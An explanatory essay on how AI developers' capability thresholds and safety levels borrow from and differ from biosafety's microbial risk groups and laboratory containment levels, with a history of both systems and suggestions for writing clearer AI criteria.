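# Capability Thresholds for AI Safeguards and the Lessons of Biosafety Classification

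## Background: graded safeguards in laboratories and AI companies

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers stronger safeguards. Most of the largest AI developers now publish such thresholds. They have promised, for example, to guard a model more tightly than an ordinary chatbot if testing suggests it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took the idea of rising levels partly from biosafety, the practice of handling dangerous microbes without infecting staff or the public. Microbiologists have sorted microbes into four hazard classes since 1969, so the older system has a long record to examine, including its mistakes.

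### Why laboratories grade their precautions

A laboratory-acquired infection is a disease caught through laboratory work. People can be infected by a needle stick, a splash, contact with an infected animal or, probably most often, an aerosol, which is a cloud of airborne droplets or particles too fine to notice. Published reports from around 1900 describe cases of typhoid, cholera and tetanus. According to the US biosafety manual, whose text appears in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), Sulkin and Pike sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections, about 3% of them fatal. Only a third of those cases had been published in the scientific literature. By 1976 the total had reached 3,921.

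These counts could not be converted into rates because nobody knew how many people worked with each microbe. The few comparisons available also suggested that laboratory workers faced a higher risk of infection. A Danish survey found hepatitis seven times as common among clinical chemistry staff as in the general population, and an English one found a fivefold risk of tuberculosis among medical laboratory workers. Spread beyond the laboratory was rare. The US Center for Disease Control recorded 109 infections at its own laboratories between 1947 and 1973, with no secondary cases in families or neighborhoods. However, laboratory-linked smallpox outbreaks in England in 1973 and 1978 produced three secondary cases.

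The causes of laboratory infections were harder to identify than the infections themselves, and surveys could tie fewer than one infection in five to a known accident. Safety staff at Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological warfare laboratory in Maryland, had the same problem. Barbeito and Kruse's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* describes a statistical study with New York University, discussed at a 1957 conference, that could not identify specific causes even though employees knew they would not be punished for reporting an exposure.

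The laboratory was able to explain one accident, in which a dropped glass Petri dish infected five people with tularemia, three of them without symptoms. Two of the safety staff re-enacted the accident by dropping 20 glass dishes that carried a stand-in bacterium, and their air samplers detected it 70 feet away in a hallway. Dropped plastic dishes released fewer bacteria into the air, so the laboratory switched to plastic.

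Other fixes cost much more. Camp Detrick did its most dangerous work in gastight cabinets, which workers reached into through attached rubber gloves. Filters cleaned the incoming air, and the exhaust passed through more filters and an incinerator. Barbeito and Kruse recall that staff struggled to make one early system leak-tight and that moving animals and materials through it took a long time. By 1960 a colleague was presenting ventilated suits as a way to protect workers fully at a lower operating cost.

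A single safety standard for all laboratories would either be too strict for a school laboratory to stay open or so lax that someone working with Lassa fever virus would eventually die. A school class growing *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium not known to cause disease in healthy adults, can work on an open bench if the students wash their hands and nobody pipettes by mouth. Work with Lassa fever virus requires airlocks or similar barriers, a shower and change room, and treatment of the air that leaves the building.

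Biosafety specialists therefore grade their precautions using two four-step scales. Risk groups rank microbes by the harm they can do to people, using criteria that include how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Group 4 is the most dangerous in most systems. Containment levels, which Americans call biosafety levels or BSLs, are sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features, ranging from the open bench of BSL-1 to the sealed suites of BSL-4.

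The numbers on the two scales often match, but they do not have to, because the protection required depends on a case-by-case risk assessment of the planned work as well as the microbe. A procedure likely to throw a virus into the air needs more protection than one that keeps the same virus in a closed tube. This is the difference between hazard, the harm a thing could do, and risk, which also includes how likely that harm is in actual use.

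### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The definition is deliberately relative. Google, for example, counts a model as frontier if its general capabilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, so developers worry about thieves as well as malicious customers.

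A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators may give it exam questions, have it try to break into a practice network, or ask specialists to attempt a dangerous task with its help. Often they want to measure uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what other tools offer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has headings for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop the system.

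A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw out its full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. It judged the resulting risk to be low.

Safeguards are the measures that a threshold triggers. Some limit what users can do with a model. Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers of these: access controls suited to each group of users, automatic filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower and closer monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. Other safeguards protect the model's weights. Under the same plans, employees needed a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the weights.

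In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that developers' safeguards, and how they test them, determine whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in that view, but a filter that fails under a common jailbreak does little good.

As in laboratories, protection costs money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Strict filters can also interfere with legitimate work, including safety testing, and Anthropic allows looser settings for partners it has vetted. Putting a developer's heaviest safeguards on every small model would be excessive, like installing an airlock in a school laboratory.

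A safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out its thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. The list predates the 2026 revisions.

In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 notice, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards.

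### What Anthropic borrowed in 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and centered on a series of graded "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which Anthropic (2023) described as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. The company also credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), who were already developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy.

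Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the risk of catastrophe, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a program that only plays chess, and required nothing. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, the company's model at the time, and similar models, which might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 would apply once access to a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. It required security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Before any release, experts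 also had to try thoroughly to provoke dangerous behavior.

Each level included the measures of the level below and added its own, as biosafety levels do. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the matching safety requirements.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model. It explained that the top biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs referred to systems that nobody had yet built. It compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it.

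The 2023 policy also departed from biosafety in a second way, which has had more practical effect. Biosafety ranks microbes separately from laboratories, but the policy used one number for both a model and its safeguards. A footnote explained that "ASL-3" properly meant a set of safety measures, as BSL-3 does, but that people would also find it useful to speak of "an ASL-3 model." Anthropic separated the two thirteen months later. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 "ASL" referred only to groups of safeguards, while a new term, "Capability Thresholds," referred to the abilities that call for them. This is much closer to the biosafety system, although Anthropic explained the change as a way to target safeguards at specific capabilities and did not cite the laboratory precedent.

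OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own tiers instead of copying the four-step ladder. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, "High" for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capability that could open new ones. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" separately for each kind of danger. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant but not severe harm.

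### Timeline

The US biosafety manual drew on two earlier schemes, the 1969 classification of microbes and a set of rules for genetic engineering. The manual's four levels parallel the four containment grades in those rules, P1 to P4. Most of the history of graded safeguards at AI companies falls within three years. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four editions of its framework in that time, and Anthropic lists nine editions of its policy.

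| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Safety staff from three US Army biological warfare laboratories hold the first Biological Safety Conference, at Camp Detrick |
| 1969 | A US government booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, sorts disease-causing microbes into four classes |
| 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources |
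| 1984 | The Centers for Disease Control and NIH publish the first edition of the US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, with biosafety levels 1 to 4 |
| 2020 | The World Health Organization's fourth *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* shifts the emphasis from fixed levels to case-by-case risk assessment |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels |
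| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2 of its Preparedness Framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and stops prescribing fixed lists of controls for future levels, having found them too rigid |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind issues version 3.1 of its framework, with the tracked levels |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.4, still current in early December, revises the threshold for AI that automates research |
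| August 2026 | OpenAI begins rewriting its framework after Astra nears the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |

### The question

Companies still write these thresholds, test their own models against them and decide what the results mean. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary, and GovAI's analysts observed that the reports it now requires still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei also set out principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing.

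Biosafety has dealt with similar problems for more than half a century. Its committees have argued over how to classify microbes, reclassified them when new evidence arrived, and tried to get laboratories to follow guidance that was often only advisory at first. What can we learn from that record about how to define capability thresholds for AI, update them, and make developers keep to them?

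## Risk groups: how microbes are ranked by hazard

Risk groups rank microbial species and strains by the harm they can do to people. Officials assign a microbe to a group before anyone has described an experiment with it, mainly by weighing how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

In the 1950s and 1960s, safety staff were still working out what evidence would show that one microbe was more dangerous to handle than another.

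### Wedum's four indicators

Arnold Wedum directed safety at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory. In his 1964 article *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols*, he reported that investigators looked into 90 illnesses on the spot there between 1953 and 1957 and found no cause for at least 65% of them. They therefore had to judge a microbe's danger largely from indirect evidence.

Barbeito and Kruse write that Wedum presented four "indicators of risk" at a safety conference in 1966. They were the number of laboratory infections, the dose that infects a person, whether inoculated animals infect uninoculated cagemates, and whether the microbe appears in an inoculated animal's urine or feces.

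Counting infections is the most direct of these measures, but a microbe that only ten people handle will cause few infections however dangerous it is.

Infectious dose avoids that problem. Wedum collected published experiments on volunteers and listed doses that made at least half of them ill. For tularemia, about 10 inhaled bacteria were enough. A broth culture held around 10 billion bacteria per milliliter, so one milliliter contained roughly a billion infectious doses. Volunteer data did not exist for every microbe, and Wedum assumed that the minimum dose was about the same in people and animals.

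The cagemate indicator came from experiments in which researchers exposed guinea pigs or monkeys to an infectious aerosol, then caged them with healthy animals to see whether the healthy ones fell ill. One early experimenter blew clean air over the exposed animals for 10 minutes and concluded that microbes on their coats posed no serious hazard. In later tests, guinea pigs exposed to *Brucella suis*, a cause of brucellosis, infected their cagemates even after an hour of air washing. Wedum presumed that the animals had shaken bacteria from their hair or breathed them out.

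Microbes in urine or feces can endanger animal caretakers, especially if dried waste becomes airborne. At the 1966 conference, a Fort Detrick colleague reported on monkeys injected with three different microbes. Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus appeared in their feces, Rift Valley fever virus in both urine and feces, and the bacterium that causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever in neither. The negative result did not prove the bacterium safe, and about a decade later Rocky Mountain spotted fever killed two employees of the Center for Disease Control, according to CDC's *Biosafety at the Center for Disease Control* (1977).

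All four indicators measure the chance of infection, not how sick an infected person becomes. A microbe that spreads easily may cause only mild illness. For example, Kruse found that Newcastle disease virus, a poultry virus, could spread to animals in cages across the room, but in people it causes conjunctivitis, which Wedum's 1964 article listed as a "nuisance" disease.

The article supplied the missing criteria in a separate eight-step ranking, from work that needed the most elaborate precautions down to classroom demonstrations with killed or weakened microbes. For experiments that deliberately spread pathogens through the air, Wedum graded the microbes by how infectious they were, how bad the disease was, and how well vaccines and drugs worked against it. This grading also involved judgment, as when Wedum put pneumonic plague in the worst grade because it was hard to treat, while acknowledging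 that it was less infectious than the others in that grade.

A companion table on protective cabinets lists tularemia twice, once in general and once for people who had received the live vaccine. The bacterium is the same in both rows, so Wedum was already treating danger as depending partly on the person exposed.

The published edition of Wedum's assessment appeared in 1969, with 530 references and summary tables covering 130 organisms or diseases.

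### The US classes of 1969 and 1974

The US government's *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* dates from the same year. An etiologic agent is a microbe that causes a disease. The fourth edition came out in 1974, and NIH used it as the basis for the list in its rules on recombinant DNA research. NIH (1994) was still publishing a revised version of the list twenty years later.

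In that version, Class 1 consisted of every microbe not listed in a higher class. Class 2 included many familiar infections, such as measles, polio, cholera and nearly all influenza viruses, as well as anthrax. Tuberculosis, plague and brucellosis were in Class 3. Class 4 contained only viruses, including Ebola, Lassa and Marburg.

Class 5 covered animal diseases that US law or Department of Agriculture policy kept out of the country, such as foot-and-mouth disease, and viruses such as smallpox that scientists could study only at a specified facility. It did not continue the same scale as the other classes. Asiatic strains of Newcastle disease virus were in Class 5 because of the import policy, however mild the infection in people, so a simple ranking by class number would have placed them above Ebola.

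Under the remainder rule, a microbe that nobody had studied fell by default into the lowest class. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces NIH's later list, with its warning that the list covers the more common agents and is "not meant to be all-inclusive". A microbe's absence from the list is therefore not evidence of safety.

The older classes also depended on both the microbe and the work done with it. The vaccine strain of yellow fever virus was in Class 2, while the wild virus was in Class 3 when researchers worked with it in laboratory glassware and Class 4 when they injected it into animals. The class of West Nile virus could go up or down depending on the conditions of use and the location of the laboratory.

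Classifying microbes by hazard made little difference if the laboratories stayed the same. After the two spotted fever deaths, CDC appointed a task force, which inspected CDC's virus laboratories in 1977 and found "little or no differentiation" between rooms for Class 2, Class 3 and potentially Class 4 agents. Most rooms were adequate only for Class 2 agents.

### Four definitions side by side

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) replaced the earlier classes with four risk groups and made assessing the planned work a separate step, so the risk group became a clearer measure of the microbe's own hazard. For example, NIH placed yellow fever virus in Group 3 and advised higher containment for animal experiments with the virus without changing its group.

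The World Health Organization (WHO), the European Union and China also use four groups. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares their definitions with those of the NIH. The table below summarizes all four sets of definitions. China numbers its groups in the opposite direction, so its own numbers are in brackets.

| Group | NIH | WHO, 2004 | EU, 2000 | China, 2004 |
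|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No association with disease in healthy adults | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals | Unlikely to cause human disease | [4] Normally causes no disease in people or animals |
| 2 | Disease is rarely serious; prevention or treatment often available | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; limited risk of spread; effective prevention and treatment available | Can cause disease and might endanger workers; unlikely to spread to the community; prevention or treatment usually available | [3] Can cause disease but normally poses no serious hazard; limited risk of spread; effective prevention and treatment |
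| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available | Usually causes serious disease but does not ordinarily spread between individuals; effective prevention and treatment available | Can cause severe disease and seriously endanger workers; may spread to the community; prevention or treatment usually available | [2] Can cause serious disease; spreads relatively easily among people or animals |
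| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment not usually available | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily; effective prevention and treatment not usually available | Causes severe disease and seriously endangers workers; may pose a high risk of spread; usually no effective prevention or treatment | [1] Can cause very serious disease; includes microbes not yet found in China |

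China numbers its risk groups in the opposite order from the EU, a difference that is the easiest to correct but perhaps also the easiest to miss. Ebola virus is in group 1 in China and group 4 in the EU, and in both systems that is the group for the most hazardous microbes.

The classifications differ more substantively on spread. Under WHO's 2004 wording, a typical Group 3 microbe does not ordinarily spread from person to person. Under the EU's wording it may, and under China's it does so fairly easily. Tuberculosis is serious, spreads through the air and is usually treatable, so it fits the EU's Group 3. Under the WHO wording, it spreads too easily for Group 3 and is too treatable for Group 4. NIH's criteria are based on severity and treatment, and spread appears only in a gloss. The current NIH text describes Group 3 as "high individual risk but low community risk", as quoted in the *Risk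 Group Database*, a reference tool from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association.

Under NIH's definitions, prevention and treatment are "often" available for Group 2, "may be" available for Group 3 and are "not usually" available for Group 4. WHO and the EU instead expect them to be available for both Groups 2 and 3, but not for Group 4. China's definitions mention treatment only for the second-lowest group.

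The authorities also differ in whose harm they count. NIH ranks microbes by their effect on healthy adults, and states that this leaves out people who have existing illnesses or weakened immunity, take certain medications, or are pregnant or breastfeeding. The EU list is also based on healthy workers and leaves employers to assess the risk to more vulnerable staff. WHO and China count harm to animals as well, so a microbe that causes severe disease in livestock but not in people could rank higher with them than with NIH.

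WHO publishes criteria for risk groups but doesn't assign individual microbes to them. It advises countries or regions to draw up their own lists, in guidance reproduced in Alfaisal University's *classification of infective microorganisms by risk group*. Some have also changed the criteria. Canada's 2022 handbook, for example, defines a Group 2 pathogen as one that can cause serious disease but is unlikely to do so. This definition separates how bad the disease can be from how often it gets that bad, while NIH's "rarely serious" combines the two.

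### Rabies: one virus in two groups

Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but a vaccine can prevent the disease even after a bite if treatment starts in time. Tian and Zheng found that the NIH puts rabies virus in Group 2, while the EU puts it in Group 3. China also gives it a 2, but China's scale is reversed, so its 2 corresponds to the EU's Group 3.

The agencies were classifying the same disease, so a disagreement about how deadly rabies is can hardly explain the gap between their rankings. Spread does not explain it either, because rabies very rarely passes between people, which if anything would favor a lower group in the EU.

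The vaccine is the most likely reason the EU and NIH rank rabies differently. The EU expects prevention or treatment to exist for both Group 2 and Group 3, so a vaccine cannot move a microbe between them. It has to classify rabies by severity, which puts it in Group 3. On NIH's sliding scale, a dependable vaccine counts in favor of Group 2.

Even so, rabies fits NIH's Group 2 poorly, because the definition also requires a disease that is "rarely serious". The listing makes sense if NIH was considering the likely disease in laboratory workers who have been vaccinated or are treated promptly. It may also partly reflect NIH's 1994 classification, which put most rabies strains in Class 2 but "street virus", the wild form that circulates among animals, in Class 3. A single entry for all rabies virus loses that distinction.

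Without the vaccine, the rabies virus would move up two risk groups with no change in its genes. Rabies would then be a lethal disease with no usual means of prevention or treatment, which is close to NIH's definition of Group 4.

### When the class depends on the state of the world

The criterion "treatment available" depends on the state of medicine at a given time and place as much as on the microbe. Other criteria also depend on time and place. China's top group includes microbes not yet found in China, so an outbreak there could weaken the reason for a microbe's listing. WHO's 2020 manual, as quoted by ABSA International, ties an agent's group to its likelihood of causing and spreading infection "in the country".

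There is a good argument for classifying this way, because a vaccinated worker is safer and a list that ignored vaccines would require costly precautions for work that no longer needed them. The same reasoning explains why the Wedum table lists tularemia twice.

A class that depends on available drugs and vaccines can go out of date. If a strain becomes resistant to the usual drug, or a manufacturer stops making a vaccine, the microbe's listed class will be too low until someone revises it. A low class is also justified only if the countermeasure reaches the people at risk, which is not guaranteed even at a leading institution. In 1977, CDC's task force recommended that the agency develop "a functioning employee immunization program". If a microbe is in a lower group because a vaccine exists, vaccination ought to be a condition of working with it at that level.

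One way around the problem is to keep the countermeasure visible. Tian and Zheng describe a formula that the EU used to rank microbes as possible terrorist weapons:

T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C

T is the threat level, B is a base score that includes how common the disease already is in Europe, M is mortality, A is the ability to spread as an aerosol, and D is the ability to spread between people. Tr is the availability of drugs and vaccines, and C is how readily someone could produce the microbe. The formula is crude, since a given value of Tr subtracts the same number of points whether the disease is mild or catastrophic. But readers who doubt that a vaccine would arrive in time can set Tr to zero and see how the score changes. They can't make that adjustment with NIH's list, which gives only a single number for each microbe, such as 2 for rabies.

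Risk groups were designed around laboratory accidents, whereas the biodefense lists assume a deliberate attack. Anthrax is in the highest threat class on the US, EU and Russian biodefense lists but below the top risk group on the laboratory lists.

### What AI criteria would have to specify

Developers face the same choices when they write capability thresholds, and a phrase such as "substantially raises the risk" leaves most of those choices unresolved. NIH at least names its reference person. An AI criterion has to specify whether the user is an amateur, a biology graduate or an experienced virologist, because the same model may help them by very different amounts. Step-by-step troubleshooting could greatly help the amateur but be almost worthless to the virologist, while the reverse could be true of an advanced design tool. If both users matter, each needs a separate threshold. Anyone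 the criterion leaves out, such as a well-funded group of specialists, needs a separate assessment, as vulnerable laboratory workers do.

The baseline for measuring uplift needs a date because the tools available to an attacker change. Anthropic's 2023 policy compared a model's information about biological weapons with what a search engine could provide, but search engines change, and the baseline may come to include other AI models. A developer that measures uplift against its competitors' latest releases could find that each new model adds little, even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Measuring against a fixed set of tools from a stated year would avoid that, although it would measure less well the difference that one more release makes.

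The rabies example bears most directly on AI in the case of countermeasures. Suppose a developer tests a model with its misuse filters on, finds that it gives little dangerous help, and places it below the threshold. If filters are required only above the threshold, the developer now appears free to remove them. The developer can avoid this by classifying the model with its own filters off and crediting them afterwards, when judging the remaining risk. Defenses outside the developer's control, such as vaccines or software patches, need the same care, because a threshold that is based on them should be reconsidered when they fail.

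A criterion along these lines might cover a model that, with its filters off, enables a person with an undergraduate biology degree and no laboratory training to complete a specified dangerous task. Similar people would have to fail the same task using textbooks and 2023 search engines, and the criterion would assume no vaccines beyond those already in general use. This is clumsy, but two evaluators who disagreed about a model could at least tell which part of the criterion they disagreed about.

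## Containment levels: how safeguards are matched to the work

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (Richardson and Barkley, 1984) sets out the four containment levels for American laboratories, each combining practices, safety equipment and building features. It treats good practice as the most important part. The main piece of equipment is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps aerosols away from the worker. Some cabinets have an open front and depend on good technique, while others are gastight. Building features such as airlocks mostly protect everyone else by keeping microbes inside if the first barriers fail.

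| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Teaching and other work with well-understood microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Standard practices on an open bench in an ordinary laboratory |
| BSL-2 | Clinical, diagnostic and teaching work with moderate-risk microbes already present in the community, such as hepatitis B virus and salmonella | Adds cabinets or other enclosures for procedures likely to create aerosols |
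| BSL-3 | Work with microbes that can infect people through the air and cause serious or lethal disease, such as tuberculosis | Adds a controlled-access zone between the laboratory and public areas, and a specialized ventilation system |
| BSL-4 | Work with dangerous, exotic microbes that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as Lassa fever virus | Adds sealed openings, airlocks or disinfectant barriers, a change and shower room, and decontamination of exhaust air |

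The steps between the levels are uneven. BSL-1 and BSL-2 use the same basic kind of building, so a laboratory can move between them largely by changing its equipment and practices. BSL-3 requires different ventilation and a different layout, which cost far more to add to an existing building.

The US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), has kept this structure. Its fifth edition says the 1984 principles, containment and risk assessment, "remain steadfast", and its sixth edition still has Biosafety Levels 1 to 4 (*BMBL 6 Appendix A*).

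### From risk group to containment level

A risk assessment can set the containment level above or below the microbe's risk group, but comparisons between biosafety and AI often skip this step. In 1984, Richardson and Barkley recommended a level at which laboratories could "ordinarily" handle each microbe safely, but expected the laboratory director to take account of unusual strains, the staff's training and the type of laboratory. Hospital laboratories have to make such judgments because they often receive blood and sputum with no diagnosis attached, and they cannot look up the risk group of a microbe they have not yet identified.

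In 1996 NIH described the process in more detail for recombinant DNA research. The investigator looks up the microbe's risk group, considers the microbe and the planned work more closely, and then chooses a containment level. For many experiments, the institutional biosafety committee, the local body that reviews planned laboratory work, must approve both the assessment and the level.

Many of the factors NIH listed describe the microbe, such as its virulence, the dose that infects a person, how long it survives in the environment, its route of spread and how easily it passes between people. NIH also listed the quantity of microbe used, the type of operation, and the availability of a vaccine or treatment. If researchers had added a gene, they had to consider whether its product might be toxic, cause allergies or affect the body in some other way.

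NIH gave no formula for combining these factors and asked investigators to use "sound judgment". A careless investigator could, for example, give credit for the same vaccine twice, because vaccine availability helps determine the risk group and then appears again in the assessment.

Dengue viruses show how an assessment can raise the level. They are in Risk Group 2, and NIH allowed laboratories to grow them at BSL-2, but it recommended higher containment for injecting them into animals or studying how they spread.

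An assessment can also lower the level. NIH allowed researchers to copy DNA from a Group 4 virus into a harmless bacterium at BSL-2 if they first demonstrated that the bacterium would contain only a "totally and irreversibly defective" fraction of the viral genome. Researchers who had not demonstrated this had to work at BSL-4.

NIH was also stricter at the top of the scale. It wrote that experiments adding recombinant DNA to Group 2 or Group 3 microbes would "usually" take place at the matching level, but it required BSL-4 for Group 4 microbes. Local committees could approve some reductions, but requests to go below a specified level generally went to NIH.

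### HIV: one virus, three sets of precautions

NIH lists HIV in Risk Group 3, but its 1996 guidance divided HIV work into three types, not all of which required a BSL-3 laboratory.

| Work with HIV | Building | Practices and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Handling blood-contaminated specimens, body fluids and tissues | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Producing research quantities of virus, handling concentrated virus, or doing anything that may create droplets or aerosols | BSL-2 | BSL-2, plus the extra practices and equipment recommended for BSL-3 |
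| Working with industrial-scale volumes of concentrated virus | BSL-3 | BSL-3 |

The recommendation for specimens covered all patients, including those with no HIV diagnosis. HIV spreads through blood and other body fluids, not through the air, so the main dangers to someone handling a blood tube are needle sticks and splashes, which special ventilation would do little to prevent.

Growing the virus raises the risk because a concentrated preparation contains much more virus than a patient's blood, and equipment such as a centrifuge can throw droplets into the air. NIH therefore required the stricter practices and equipment of BSL-3 but still allowed the work in a BSL-2 building. It required a BSL-3 building only at industrial scale, where one spill could release a large amount of concentrated virus.

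This arrangement protects workers without making every hospital that tests blood build a BSL-3 laboratory. However, it is harder to apply than a rule that every Group 3 agent requires BSL-3. NIH's passage on HIV gave no volume at which research scale became industrial scale, so two committees could reasonably disagree about a laboratory expanding its production.

### Why WHO reorganized its manual

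The first three editions of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual, published in 1983, 1993 and 2004, used risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO stopped organizing its guidance around them in the *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020). According to its foreword, the two scales had led to the misconception that a microbe's risk group "directly corresponds" to a laboratory's biosafety level.

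Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues had proposed the change and argued for it at greater length in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, published in *Science* in 2018. Kojima coordinated WHO's revision, so the article is best read as the revisers' own case for it.

Kojima and colleagues blamed the confusion partly on numbering. Because risk groups and biosafety levels both ran from 1 to 4, people assumed that Group 2 microbes belonged at BSL-2, Group 3 at BSL-3 and Group 4 at BSL-4. Laboratories that made this assumption did not routinely assess the risks of their own work. The 2004 edition of WHO's manual had encouraged local risk assessment, but Kojima and colleagues thought it had not done enough to correct the habit.

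Laboratories typically handled the Ebola virus, for example, only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure, and this may have led countries to build more of these expensive facilities than they needed. WHO illustrates why the procedure matters with a vial of infected blood, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

Technology had also changed the work. The first WHO manual came out the year a chemist invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of detecting a microbe by copying its genetic material. A laboratory can run a PCR test without growing the microbe, so staff face much less risk than they do with a culture. A classification based on the microbe alone cannot reflect this lower risk.

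Cost was another major concern. High-containment laboratories need complicated ventilation and waste systems, and their owners often fail to budget for maintenance. Kojima and colleagues argued that most laboratories in poorer countries could not run such facilities without outside funding, and often lacked local engineers to repair them. Building one showpiece laboratory could also take money from ordinary laboratories and leave them less safe.

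The new manual has three tiers:

- **Core requirements** apply to all laboratories, even where the risk is minimal. They include good technique, training, protective equipment and waste treatment.
- **Heightened control measures** apply when the core requirements cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A laboratory might add a safety cabinet or extra protective equipment, depending on what could go wrong.
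- **Maximum containment measures** are a detailed and strict set of precautions for very high-risk work, especially where an escape could be catastrophic.

ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) matches the old BSL-2 and BSL-3 material to heightened measures and BSL-4 to maximum containment. The biggest change is for laboratories doing mid-level work, which now choose precautions for their particular risks. Laboratories doing the most dangerous work must still follow a mostly fixed list of precautions.

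To choose its precautions, a laboratory gathers information about the microbe, the procedure, the staff and the building. It estimates how likely an exposure is and how bad the consequences would be, then plans and applies controls, and later reviews them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must add controls or stop the work.

WHO (2021) gave COVID-19 testing as an example of the approach. Safeguards differed across three activities that involved the same virus. People used rapid tests outside laboratories, PCR testing required its own precautions, and virologists who isolated the live virus worked under heightened controls.

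### The objection: a clear trigger is easier to check

Matching each risk group to a biosafety level makes compliance much easier to check. An inspector looks up the microbe, finds the required level and sees whether the laboratory meets it. Under case-by-case assessment, the inspector also has to judge whether the laboratory's reasoning is sound, and a laboratory that wants to save money has an incentive to find that its work is low-risk.

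Laboratories will also reach different answers. WHO acknowledged in a draft of the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* that assessments and controls "may vary considerably" between laboratories and countries. Some of that variation is deliberate, because a laboratory with frequent power cuts faces different risks from one with a reliable supply. But two laboratories with identical conditions may also disagree because one is more cautious.

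Many places lack people who can make these judgments well. *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a shortage of training, qualified staff and research support in the field. Supporters of the risk-based approach also recognize the difficulty. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), including Kojima, list resistance to change, unfamiliar methods and inconsistent attitudes to risk among the obstacles in their review, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*.

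Parts of this objection have good replies. A fixed rule also needs expertise, because someone has to maintain the ventilation it requires. An inspector may also confirm that a laboratory has the right doors and filters but miss that its staff are badly trained. WHO's core requirements still provide a minimum that inspectors can check. Kojima and colleagues accepted that risk groups could be useful in national regulation if governments updated them regularly.

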